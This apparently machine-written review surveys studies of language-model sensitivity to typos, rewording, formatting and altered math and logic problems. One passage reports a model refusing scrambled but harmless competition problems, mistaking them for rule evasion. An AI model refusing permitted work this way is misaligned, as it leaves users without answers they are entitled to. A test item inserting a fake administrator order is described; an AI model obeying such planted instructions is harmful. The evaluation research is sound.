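GPT-5.4 scored 86.6% with or without long reasoning, but for different reasons. The table shows its consistency by type of question.

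| Type of question | No reasoning | High reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nested negation | 50% | 94% |
| Conditional fallacies | 84% | 98% |
| Propositional logic | 86% | 100% |
| Syllogisms | 94% | 94% |
| De Morgan's laws | 100% | 100% |
| Inference in several steps | 100% | 100% |
| Quantifiers | 92% | 20% |

Long reasoning made GPT-5.4 consistent on 22 more families of nested negation questions, which contain several negations each. It also gained 7 families in propositional logic, which covers rules such as the one about rain, and 7 in conditional fallacies, such as concluding that an animal is a dog because all dogs are mammals and the animal is a mammal. These gains total 36 families, the same number that GPT-5.4 lost on quantifiers.

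On the 250 quantifier questions, GPT-5.4 answered "Cannot be determined" 5 times without reasoning and 119 times with it. According to the answer key, all of these answers were wrong, and they were its only quantifier errors with reasoning. With reasoning, it gave this answer to 24 of the 50 base questions, which explains nearly all of its drop in base accuracy. Excluding quantifier questions, long reasoning would have raised its consistency from 86% to 98%.

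Gu and Chen interpret this as excessive caution, but errors in the answer key could partly explain it. In modern logic, "All unicorns have horns" doesn't imply that any unicorn exists, so it doesn't follow that some unicorn has a horn. If some of the questions move from "all" to "some," "Cannot be determined" is a defensible answer. Gu and Chen don't print any of the quantifier questions, so readers can't check whether they do. They reviewed every question by hand but didn't measure how often independent reviewers agreed on the answers.

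Not every reasoning model reacts this way, since o4-mini got 90% of the quantifier rewrites right. Long reasoning also had mixed effects in *BrainBench* (2026), a test of common sense, where it raised the overall scores of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 by about 3 points but lowered their scores on several types of question.

### Would people pass?

The nested-negation questions include "Is it NOT the case that it is NOT true that cats are mammals?" and a version with a third negation. Few people write like this, and many would probably get such questions wrong. In *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025), people were right only 28% of the time on "depth charge" sentences, which also stack negations. Across the study's difficult sentence types, people also averaged 28%, while GPT-5 with extended thinking averaged 89%.

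Gu and Chen suggest that negation causes much more trouble for language models than for people, but they tested no people on CRTBench. Without the nested-negation families, GPT-5.4's consistency would have risen from 87% to 93%, which is close to what independent errors would give. Most of its weakness is therefore in questions that people would also find hard. The same can't be true of GPT-5.4-mini, because even if it had failed the contrapositive in all 50 nested-negation families, about 30 of its contrapositive failures would be in other types of question.

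Evidence is mixed on how well strong models handle negation in general. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models with overall scores above 90% mostly handled it well, although GPT-4o fell to chance or below on some patterns. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports that even the best models had trouble with basic ideas about negation in formal proofs.

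### Templates and a single prompt

CRTBench's questions come from templates, and Gu and Chen used one main prompt, so their scores may depend on how they phrased a negation. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) tested 29 models on 14,320 questions about words such as "probably" and "might". Asking whether a conclusion is "not correct" instead of "incorrect" changed accuracy by up to 64 points, although the meaning was the same.

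One reason may be that English speakers can take a negative question in two ways. "Is it not probable that she will come?" can be a neutral question, but it can also invite the listener to agree that she probably will. CRTBench's "Is the ground not wet?" has the same ambiguity, so a "yes" from a model might mean that the ground *is* wet.

Hasan and colleagues also found that most models favoured either "yes" or "no" regardless of the question. To expose this bias, they measured each model's accuracy separately on questions where "yes" was right and questions where "no" was right, and used the lower figure as its score. Only 9 of the 29 models scored better than chance. CRTBench's negation flip guards against this bias, because a model that always answers "yes" would fail it. GPT-5.4-mini passed the flip 95% of the time, so a general preference for one answer can't explain its low consistency.

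CRTBench also doesn't measure how often a model changes its answer when it sees the same question again. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) measured this with longer problems in *When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't*. In each problem, the model must decide whether a statement follows from a set of facts and rules. They rewrote the rules in equivalent forms, such as changing "if A, then B" to "not A, or B", and mixed several kinds of rewrite in one set of problems.

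Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Qwen3-Next and the reasoning model o3 changed between 21% and 38% of their answers when the rules took these mixed forms. That was about 20 points more than when the researchers reran the original problems. Accuracy fell by up to 20 points, so many of the changes may have happened because the new rules were harder to use.

Liu and colleagues compared the mixed set with a set that used only one kind of rewrite, to separate the effects of difficulty and form. Qwen3-Next gave different answers to the two versions of 19% of problems, compared with 2.6% when it was given the same problem twice. For o3, 12.5% of answers went from right to wrong and 10.8% from wrong to right. If the mixed set had only been harder, nearly all the changes would have been from right to wrong. So the form of a rule affects the answer, even for a reasoning model. On CRTBench, o4-mini may have scored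 high partly because the questions are short.

Explaining the equivalence rules in the prompt made little difference. Gemini's accuracy on the mixed problems rose from 67.7% to 70.4%, while Qwen3-Next's fell from 66.9% to 66.1%.

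## Do typos, rewording and formatting still change the answers of strong models?

Restating a logical rule can make a problem harder, but a typo, a doubled space or a different layout normally makes little difference to how easily people can answer a question. Such changes are also common in what users type. CheckList made similar edits to classifier inputs in its invariance tests, and newer studies make them to questions and instructions for general-purpose models.

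### How Brittlebench edits its questions

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, from Meta and two universities, edited existing tests in 15 ways, which fall into four groups:

- Word-level edits add typos or extra spaces, delete common words such as "of", or split and merge words.
- Padding puts five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the text.
- Added context gives the model a persona, makes an emotional appeal or adds an explanatory restatement of the question.
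- Paraphrases, which GPT-4o wrote, change the question's vocabulary, its grammar or both.

The questions came from six multiple-choice tests. MMLU, ARC and GPQA cover academic subjects from school to graduate level, TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, MathQA has math problems, and LogiQA has logic puzzles. The models were Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and six open models with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families.

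An edit counted as preserving the meaning if the question kept the same correct answer and all the information needed to find it. GPT-5 checked 2,400 questions with the four riskiest types of edit (typos and deleted, split or merged words) and found that only five failed this test. For example, splitting the words in "greater than" can obscure a comparison.

This check may have been too lenient. Three experts judged a smaller sample, and GPT-5's judgments matched theirs 94% of the time. Since GPT-5 flagged almost no questions, the experts probably considered most of the other 6% damaged. Damaged questions could therefore explain part of the drop in accuracy from word-level edits.

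### Separating hard questions from unstable answers

A model may fail a question in every wording because it is too hard, or fail it only in some wordings. To separate the two, Romanou and colleagues score each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. They then split the variance of these scores, a measure of how much they differ, into two parts:

total variance = variance between the questions' average scores + average variance within each question

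A model's brittleness score is the share of total variance that occurs within questions, which reflects sensitivity to wording. The remaining variance is between questions and reflects their difficulty.

Suppose a model answers two questions in three wordings each:

| | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Average | Variance within the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
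| Question B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/9 |

The overall average is 2/3, so the total variance is 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9. Each question's average is 1/3 away from the overall average, which makes the variance between questions (1/3)² = 1/9. The average variance within a question is (0 + 2/9)/2 = 1/9. The brittleness score is therefore 50%.

Now suppose that a better model also gets the second wording of question B right. Its accuracy is 83% instead of 67%, and the average variance within a question is still 1/9. But the variance between questions falls to 1/36, so the brittleness score rises to 80%. The score can therefore rise because fewer questions are hard for a model, even though its answers are just as stable.

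Romanou and colleagues report that wording accounts for roughly half the variance in most of the open models and more than a quarter in the commercial ones. If a model has 80% accuracy and wording accounts for half the variance (a brittleness score of 50%), its answers to two randomly chosen wordings of a question will differ in correctness about 16% of the time, not half the time. The scores include any random variation in a model's answers, because each model was tested on each version only once.

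### Are larger models less sensitive?

The table shows how many points of accuracy each model lost to the most harmful edit in each group, averaged over the six tests. The last column is the mean of the four groups.

| Model | Original accuracy | Word-level | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 | 5.1 |
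| Qwen3, 32B | 81.5 | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 3.6 |
| Qwen3, 8B | 78.5 | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3, 4B | 75.7 | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 4.6 |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | 66.4 | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 4.2 |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 64.7 | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 43.5 | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 | 11.5 |

Romanou and colleagues conclude that frontier models are sensitive in much the same way as smaller open ones. Their conclusion fits the word-level edits, which lowered each model's score by between 6.5 and 9.4 points. The differences between models are well within the margin of error, since the 95% interval for the drop is 4 to 10 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 5 to 17 for the smallest Llama.

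That description fits the other edits poorly. Padding lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by about 2 points and the smallest Llama's by about 22, and the intervals for the two drops don't overlap. Within Llama 3.1, going from 8 billion to 70 billion parameters halved the mean drop. Llama 3.3's score fell less than that of Llama 3.1 at the same size, so training matters too.

The Qwen models don't rank by size because quotation marks around the text lowered the 8-billion-parameter version's score by 16.5 points. Without the padding group, the mean loss falls steadily with size, from 3.7 to 3.4 and then 3.0 points, although these differences are small. A leading commercial model isn't always steadier. GPT-5 lost more than the largest Qwen and Llama 3.3, mainly because it was the only model whose score dropped much when the text was paraphrased.

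The paraphrases may have been an easy test for the other models. As Romanou and colleagues point out, a language model wrote them, which may have made the questions more uniform and so easier to read.

### Other evidence on size

The choice of measure matters in an older comparison, *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, in which Cao, Cai and colleagues concluded that larger models are not more robust. They scored models by the estimated chance, in percent, that GPT-4 Turbo would prefer a model's response to one of GPT-4 Turbo's own.

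| Model | Worst wording | Average | Best wording | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B | 5.4 | 19.5 | 43.5 | 13.3 |
| Llama 2, 13B | 4.8 | 24.0 | 52.1 | 16.3 |
| Llama 2, 70B | 9.4 | 29.2 | 54.9 | 15.6 |

The standard deviation across the eleven wordings was larger for the 70-billion-parameter model than for the smallest, which lost nearly every comparison and so had little room to vary. As a share of the average score, it was 68% for the smallest model and 53% for the largest. The largest model also scored higher on its worst wordings than the other models did on theirs. The gap between best and worst wordings is probably exaggerated too, because the highest and lowest of eleven noisy scores are likely to be extreme partly by chance.

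Newer studies also disagree about the effect of size. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) reports that sensitivity falls systematically as models in the same family get larger, and that including a single worked example in the prompt reduces it substantially. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), a study of small models that make quick decisions, heavy typos changed 16% of answers from a 0.8-billion-parameter model and 6% from a 9-billion-parameter model.

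*LANTERN* (2026), however, reports no clear correlation between model size and robustness to edited questions. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, two of the more resilient models had only 2 billion parameters. Their accuracy may already have been too low to fall much.

Among models that answer questions about images, larger ones are not consistently less sensitive to prompt format. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) reports that changes in prompt format moved accuracy by 7.1 points for a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters and 2.6 points for one with 32 billion. For Gemma 3, accuracy moved more for the larger model (5.9 points) than for the smaller one (3.9 points). The accuracy of the GPT-5.2 models also varied substantially.

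### One character between the examples

Some of the largest effects come from the character that separates worked examples in a prompt, a detail few users would think about. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried 30 punctuation marks and symbols as the separator and changed nothing else.

On MMLU, the gap between scores with the best and worst separators was 18 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 24 for Qwen2.5 7B and 29 for Gemma 2 9B. Su and colleagues could put any of the three models in first place by choosing the separator. Size didn't help on a test of common sense, where the gap was 29 points for the 8-billion-parameter Llama and 40 for the 70-billion one.

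GPT-4o had the widest gap on MMLU, scoring 78.6% when "@" separated the examples and 33.0% when "?" did. Its average over all 30 separators was 69.3%, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points. Based on these figures, the question mark alone accounts for more than half of the variance, so GPT-4o's scores varied far less across most of the other separators.

The models may have had trouble identifying where one example ended and the next began. When Su and colleagues specified the separator character in the prompt, Qwen2.5 gained 14 points on MMLU. A line break, which many people would use anyway, also worked well.

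### Is the model wrong, or the scoring?

A low score may also mean that a model gave the right answer in a form the scoring program couldn't read. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that this explains much of the sensitivity earlier studies reported. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, using twelve versions of the instructions that varied the wording and the answer format but not the question.

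They first scored the answers with the usual automatic methods. For multiple-choice questions, the program compared the probabilities the model assigned to the options, without checking a written answer. For open questions, it extracted the answer and matched it against the official one using fixed rules. They then had Gemini 2.0 Flash judge whether the model's response meant the same as the official answer.

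On ARC, the automatic method scored Gemma 2 anywhere from 25% to 90% depending on the instructions, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With Gemini as the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. The ranking of the four open models also became much more stable, with the average correlation between rankings under different instructions rising from 0.30 to 0.92 (1 means the order never changes).

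Fixed rules can work if they recognise equivalent answers. On MATH, where the program did this for mathematical expressions, its results were about as stable as the judge's.

*JudgeSense* (2026) objects that a judge model is sensitive to how its instructions are worded, so researchers need to measure that sensitivity too. Hua and colleagues did check their judge, Gemini, against GPT-4o-mini, which gave nearly the same scores on ARC, and against people, who closely agreed with it on 600 answers from each benchmark.

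Similar scoring problems probably affect *Brittlebench*, whose scoring program counts only answers inside a special tag. Llama 3.1 8B scored 10.7% with worked examples in the prompt and quotation marks around the text. Guessing would score about 20–25%, so many of the model's answers were probably unreadable to the scoring program rather than wrong.

*Brittlebench*'s scores on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, also look too low. It reports 54% for Llama 3.3 70B on the unedited problems, while *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 95% for the same model on a sample of 100. For Qwen3 32B, *Brittlebench* reports 65% and *Same Question, Different Answers* reports 94%. The prompts differ between studies, but gaps of 30 to 40 points suggest that the scoring program missed many right answers. If so, changes in *Brittlebench*'s GSM8K scores are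 weak evidence about the models' reasoning.

Edits to a programming prompt can break a model's code even when the model has understood the problem. On HumanEval, a test of short programs, word-level edits cut Qwen3 32B's score from 37% to 1%. The model often copied the broken words into its code, writing "numbe r" for "number", so the program failed to run. The logic was often sound, but this is still a failure because a good programmer would repair the name.

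### Stable averages can hide unstable answers

Better scoring doesn't remove all the sensitivity. When people marked the answers in Hua and colleagues' study, only 73% of questions got the same mark under all twelve versions of the instructions. On GPQA, which has the hardest questions, only 52% did. So for nearly half of the GPQA questions, Gemma 2 was right under some instructions and wrong under others. The average stayed steady because gains on some questions cancelled losses on others.

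Hua and colleagues interpret these figures as a sign of stability, which is reasonable for comparing two models on a whole benchmark. But a user who asks one GPQA question in one format can't rely on an average. The human check covered only 50 questions and one model per benchmark.

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues reworded the questions themselves and found the same pattern. They tested 13 models on factual and mathematical questions with free-form answers, and turned off random variation in the models' choice of words. On SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, GPT-4.1 scored 38.3% on the original wordings and 38.4% when they took its most common result across the different wordings. Yet the two results differed for 14% of the questions, for example because GPT-4.1 had declined to answer the original wording.

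Their results for GSM8K show how far size reduces this kind of instability.

| Model | Accuracy, original wording | Average change across wordings | Questions with inconsistent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6B | 62.7% | −4.4 | 47.6% |
| Qwen3, 1.7B | 83.1% | −5.7 | 31.7% |
| Qwen3, 4B | 90.8% | −5.2 | 23.1% |
| Qwen3, 8B | 93.2% | −6.3 | 20.8% |
| Qwen3, 14B | 94.6% | −5.6 | 17.2% |
| Qwen3, 32B | 94.2% | −5.4 | 16.5% |
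| GPT-4.1 | 94.0% | −4.3 | 15.1% |

The improvement with size slows down at around 15%. Some of the remaining effect may come from faulty paraphrases. Weak and strong models lost about the same number of points on average, as they would if a few paraphrases had changed the problem. People who checked a sample agreed that 92% to 98% of the paraphrases, depending on the dataset, had exactly the same meaning as the original. If 3% were faulty and each problem had five paraphrases, about 14% of problems would have at least one faulty paraphrase.

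The worst wording depends on both the model and the question, so users can't avoid these errors by learning which wordings are bad. The three Llama 2 models that Cao and colleagues tested shared the same worst wording on only 2% of requests. In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) traced 54% of the variation on individual examples in four other models to the combination of a particular wording with a particular example. Training on many wordings in a way that reconciles their conflicting effects nearly halved that variation in some models.

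### Typos in newer models

The newest text model in these studies is GPT-5.4, and AI companies have since released stronger ones. Zhu and colleagues tested it on four tasks: yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ), practical common sense (PIQA), choosing how a text continues (HellaSwag) and GSM8K. They changed one in ten words by either replacing a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard ("expkains") or swapping two adjacent letters ("meltde").

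| Model | Original accuracy | Loss from wrong keys | Loss from swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 90.8 | 9.3 | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 90.5 | 14.7 | 8.7 |
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| Qwen3.5, 9B | 86.9 | 13.7 | 16.7 |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 80.4 | 12.4 | 17.2 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 69.6 | 14.6 | 15.7 |
| Mistral, 7B | 58.8 | 11.2 | 12.9 |

Swapping letters hurt the OpenAI models much less than the small open models, but their advantage was smaller when the typos came from pressing the wrong key. GPT-5.4 without reasoning lost about as much performance as GPT-4o, an older model. Adding "um" or "you know" to the prompt barely affected the open models, probably because a filler word leaves the other words intact, while a typo breaks a word into unfamiliar pieces.

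The losses on GSM8K are partly due to a flaw in the test, because the typos could also alter numbers. A model given 61 instead of 16 may solve the altered problem correctly and still get no credit. Among GSM8K problems that the open models had first solved, swapped characters caused an error in 77% of cases when they affected a number and 33% when they didn't. Typos in ordinary words therefore do cause errors, but fewer than the overall figures suggest. On the other three tasks, swapped letters lowered the score of GPT-5.4 without reasoning by less than 2 points on average.

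### Does reasoning help with typos?

Romanou and colleagues found that writing out its reasoning made Claude Opus 4.5 slightly less sensitive to typos, deleted words or extra spaces in questions. These edits lowered its accuracy by 2.8 points when it answered directly and by 2.4 points when it wrote out its reasoning.

Even this small benefit of reasoning may only reflect higher accuracy before the edits. The edits raised the error rate from 8.0% to 10.8% without reasoning and from 7.0% to 9.4% with it, an increase of about a third in both cases. GPT-5, which rated the reasoning for coherence and completeness, also scored it slightly lower after the edits.

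The same three edits lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 5.1 points in the main results, nearly twice as much as in this comparison. The comparison left out questions for which the program couldn't find an answer in the model's response, so unreadable answers may account for some of the difference. It also gave more weight to tests with more questions.

In Zhu and colleagues' study, wrong-key typos lowered GPT-5.4's score by 14.7 points with reasoning and 9.3 without it. They suggest that during a long chain of reasoning, the model builds on an early misreading instead of correcting it. But they couldn't inspect GPT-5.4's internal workings, and the effect varied between tasks. Reasoning increased the loss from 6 points to 23 on HellaSwag, which accounts for most of the overall difference, but reduced it from 16 points to 8 on PIQA. With only 100 questions per task, these results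 don't establish that reasoning generally makes typos more harmful.

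## Do reasoning models still solve a problem after it has been altered?

A typo that turns 16 into 61 creates a new math problem with a new answer. Researchers also change the numbers on purpose and work out the new answer, to find out whether a model can solve a problem or has only memorised it. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) did this with 100 problems from GSM8K. They replaced the names and numbers in each problem with variables and added rules for filling them in, for example that a division must give a whole number. A program then produced 50 versions of each problem, or 5,000 in total.

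Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 25 models, most of them open models with 2 billion to 27 billion parameters. The others included GPT-4o and two early reasoning models from OpenAI, o1-mini and o1-preview. Changing the names in a problem affected scores less than changing the numbers. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original problems was above the middle of the range of scores on the new versions. The models may have seen the originals in training, or the new numbers may have made the arithmetic harder, although the researchers chose numbers close to the original ones.

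Scores also varied between the 50 sets of 100 problems, with a gap between the best and worst sets of more than 12 points for Gemma 2 9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. If a model gets 80% of all versions right and its errors fall at random, its best and worst sets will differ by about 18 points on average, so these gaps don't mean that some sets were harder. They do mean that the models solved some versions of a problem and failed others.

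### Five small kiwis

The largest drops came from adding an irrelevant clause. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, so he has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. The altered version adds that five of Sunday's kiwis "were a bit smaller than average". Both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

Clauses like this cut Phi-3-mini's accuracy by more than 65%, and o1-preview's accuracy also fell significantly. Showing a model eight solved versions of the same problem, without the extra clause, generally didn't help. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were imitating solutions from their training data, where a remark like the one about small kiwis usually calls for a subtraction.

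However, some of the clauses may not have been clearly irrelevant. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated the test on two Anthropic models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, and on GPT-4o, all in March 2026. The original altered problems were never public, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new clauses for 945 problems. Across all 945, scores fell about as much as in 2024. GPT-5.5 judged only 117 of the clauses to be truly irrelevant, and on those problems scores fell by 0 to 2 points, which is within the margin of error.

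One rejected clause said a review had found that three of a basketball player's baskets were worth two points instead of three, so a careful reader might well change the total. A clause that passed offered a discount on orders of 50 or more anchors, which didn't apply to the order in the problem.

This result is better evidence about the questions than about progress since 2024. The repeat used the version of GPT-4o that was current when the original study appeared, and in that study its accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.0%. The filter may also have removed some real failures, because a clause that one language model labels ambiguous is likely to mislead another. When a question asks how many kiwis Oliver has, the unusually small ones should count, although *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* defends models that leave them out on the grounds that nobody would otherwise mention their size.

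### The same 100 problems, altered in more ways

*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) used the same 100 problems but made seven kinds of change, each at up to five levels. Six of the seven kinds leave the correct answer unchanged. A language model wrote 5,673 altered problems, of which 4,473 passed automatic checks.

Golsefid's main score is stability, which gives more weight to heavily altered problems:

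stability = (sum of the amounts of change in the problems a model gets right) / (sum of the amounts of change in all the problems)

The amount of change, from 0 to 1, measures how much the new text differs from the original. Suppose one problem has a change of 0.1 and another 0.4, and a model solves only the first. Its accuracy is 50%, but its stability is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.4), or 20%.

The table shows stability in percent, except in the first row, which gives ordinary accuracy on the unaltered problems.

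| Change | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o-mini | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0 | 94.3 | 89.3 | 72.3 |
| Rewording | 96.5 | 91.7 | 86.7 | 68.5 |
| Misspellings and other noise | 98.9 | 93.5 | 85.3 | 47.2 |
| Formatting | 98.5 | 94.6 | 81.2 | 73.2 |
| Irrelevant sentences | 96.6 | 94.7 | 68.3 | 72.9 |
| Extra background | 99.0 | 93.4 | 64.8 | 77.6 |
| Conflicting instructions | 87.1 | 74.0 | 69.2 | 56.1 |

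The two stronger models stayed within 3 points of their original accuracy on everything except conflicting instructions. o4-mini's scores suggest that few of the altered problems were faulty. GPT-4o-mini did much worse when the problem contained irrelevant sentences, even at the mildest level. Phi-4-mini, the weakest model overall, had no trouble with these sentences but lost 25 points to misspellings and other noise, so a model's general ability doesn't predict which changes will lower its accuracy.

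The conflicting instructions range from a mild suggestion to a supposed order from an administrator. o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash fell below 80% of their original accuracy only at the strongest level. These errors aren't clearly failures of reasoning, because to do well on the test, a model has to ignore an instruction in the user's own message.

The seventh kind of change makes a problem impossible to answer, and the model should point this out. The models did so for 92% to 95% of problems with missing information. The three commercial models did so for only 7% to 8% of problems with an impossible premise, and o4-mini did no better than GPT-4o-mini. The prompt asked for a final number, which may have encouraged the models to calculate one. They could still do this when the premise was impossible, but not when a number was missing.

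### Does writing code help?

Unlike a computer program, a model can make arithmetic mistakes when a problem's numbers change. In *Reasoning, Code, or Both?*, Kutakh (2026) tested whether writing code makes a model more robust, using Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1,000 of the altered problems from Mirzadeh and colleagues. The model either reasoned in words, wrote one Python program, or wrote and ran code one step at a time.

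| Method | Original problems | Altered problems | Right, then wrong | Wrong, then right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning in words | 97.9% | 96.6% | 18 | 5 |
| One program | 97.2% | 95.5% | 31 | 14 |
| Code in steps | 96.4% | 95.0% | 25 | 11 |

Writing code didn't help, and the differences between the methods are small enough to be due to chance. The model already did the arithmetic reliably in words. Its errors came mostly from misreading the problem, and a program based on a misreading also gives the wrong answer.

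The 1,000 problems come from only 100 templates, so a few templates can have a large effect. On one template, both coding methods failed 9 of 11 versions, while reasoning in words failed 2. In it, Allan buys "40 fewer corns than the number of cannolis", which could mean the cannolis he has just bought or all the ones he now has. Some of the remaining drop may therefore come from unclear wording.

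Newer tests make larger changes. *GSM-SEM* (2026) presents a method that rewrites a problem's story but keeps its final answer, so researchers can produce new versions without working out new answers. But a model that has memorised the original answer might still be marked correct.

### Competition problems in disguise

School problems do little to distinguish strong models. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) used problems from AIME, a difficult American competition for high school students. They applied 13 transformations, in four groups, that change how each problem looks on the page but keep its mathematics and answer the same.

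| Group | What happens to the text | Do words stay readable? |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution | Adds "not not" before words, swaps words for their opposites, or wraps them in labels | Yes |
| Mixing | Alternates the problem with a second one by line, word or character | Yes, except by character |
| Reversal | Reverses the order of the sentences, the words, or the letters in each word | Yes, except by letter |
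| Grid | Writes the text in a zigzag, around a rectangle, or back and forth in rows or columns | Partly, in rows and around the rectangle |

For every transformation except "not not", the prompt included instructions for recovering the original text. In the version with opposites, for instance, the task might be to find the "most" number, with a note that "most" means "least".

On altered problems, GPT-5.4 lost 3% of its accuracy on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%. Open-weight reasoning models did much worse, with Nemotron-7B losing 53% and Qwen3-30B losing 47%.

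Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, mostly because it refused to answer. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified the scrambled text as an attempt to get around its rules. A refusal is still a failure for the user, but it doesn't show whether the model could have solved the problem, and more training in mathematics would not stop the refusals.

### Understanding a problem or decoding it?

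The substitutions come closest to testing understanding, because a model has to keep track of what each word means while it solves the problem. All the models handled the substitutions relatively well. The open models had the most trouble with transformations that break words into separate characters. Qwen3-30B and a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model scored zero on the zigzag and on problems mixed character by character.

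Like typos, scattered letters break words into unfamiliar pieces, so they are much harder for a language model than for a person with a pencil. The direction of the text also matters. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 99% of the 2024 problems when the text ran back and forth in rows, but 65% when the same text ran up and down in columns.

Golikov and colleagues scored only the final answer, so their results don't show whether a model failed to recover the original question or recovered it but couldn't solve it. They also counted an attempt as a failure if it reached 32,000 tokens. Nemotron-7B used 27,000 on average for text written around a rectangle and got every answer wrong, so many of its attempts may have reached the limit. A model with access to a Python interpreter could undo all of these disguises with short scripts, as the researchers did to check their work.

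Another experiment removed the decoding step and instead gave models several ordinary problems in one prompt, scoring only the last. Every open model, from 7 billion to 120 billion parameters, did worse on the last problem than when given that problem alone. The leading closed models were less affected.

Golikov and colleagues think a model's reasoning about earlier problems distracts it from later ones. In the open models they examined, the middle and later layers gave 10% to 16.5% of their attention to the earlier problems. That fits their explanation, but attention to earlier text doesn't by itself cause errors.

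More ordinary changes to competition problems would be a better guide to everyday use, but the evidence so far is thin. Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, are building templates for olympiad problems and give some early results, which are selected examples, not averages. GPT-5.2 solved one problem every time but a reworded version only 60% of the time. Typos cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate on another problem from 60% to 30%. All the percentages are multiples of ten, which suggests about ten attempts per version. With so few attempts, a fall from six successes to three could easily be chance.

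### Logic puzzles with the same answer

A small edit to a logic puzzle can change its rules without changing its solution. Thatikonda, Buntine and Shareghi (2026), in *Beyond Surface Forms*, translated puzzles into formal logic and swapped one operator at a time, such as "less than" for "greater than". They kept an edit only if a solver confirmed that the original answer was still right. Gemini 2.5 Flash then translated the new rule back into English, so a blue book that was to the right of a yellow one might now be to its left. Reviewers accepted 89 of 90 sample translations.

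Average accuracy hardly changed, but many individual results did. On FOLIO, a set of questions about whether a conclusion follows from given facts, Gemma 3 27B got 95 of 117 questions right before the edits and 96 after one edit. Only 68 of the questions had a valid edit, and the model's result changed on 11 of those, with 6 going from wrong to right and 5 from right to wrong.

Thatikonda and colleagues calculate the average in a way that also keeps it steady. Only 26 of the FOLIO questions allowed a second edit, and the other 91 kept their original results. Seven of the 26 results changed, but even if all had gone from right to wrong, overall accuracy would have dropped by only 6 points.

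Gemini 2.5 Flash was also tested with its reasoning mode on. The table shows how often its result changed between the original question and the edited one.

| Test | One edit | Two edits | Three edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical Deduction (putting objects in order) | 0.8% | 0% | 0% |
| FOLIO | 11.8% | 19.2% | not given |
| AR-LSAT (puzzles from a law school entrance exam) | 11.2% | 16.1% | 23.1% |

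The model was very stable on the simple ordering puzzles and less stable on the harder tests. Only the 23.1% figure (6 of 26 questions) was statistically significant. These rates also include any changes that would have occurred if the model had seen the same question twice, which Liu and colleagues measured separately in their study of rewritten rules.

A model whose answers rarely change when a problem is edited doesn't always reason well. On FOLIO, the smallest Gemma model changed its answer 41% of the time after one edit, and using more computation on each answer cut that to 3%. But its accuracy didn't improve and was only 41%, not far above the 33% expected from guessing among three answers.

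Edits that changed the right answer lowered Gemma 3 27B's accuracy on FOLIO by 23 points, while single edits that kept the answer raised it by about 4. The model still gave the old answer to 28% of the questions whose answer had changed. It may have remembered the original questions, but with only three possible answers, about half of random errors would match the old answer by chance. The edits may also have made the questions harder. Thatikonda and colleagues didn't report this test for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

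### How much did reasoning training help?

Reasoning training doesn't seem to be the main reason models now do better on altered school problems. o1-mini had that training and still subtracted the small kiwis, while GPT-4o, which did not have it, lost almost no accuracy when the extra clauses were clearly irrelevant. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost about a point on new names and numbers when its answer simply began with "Let's think step by step".

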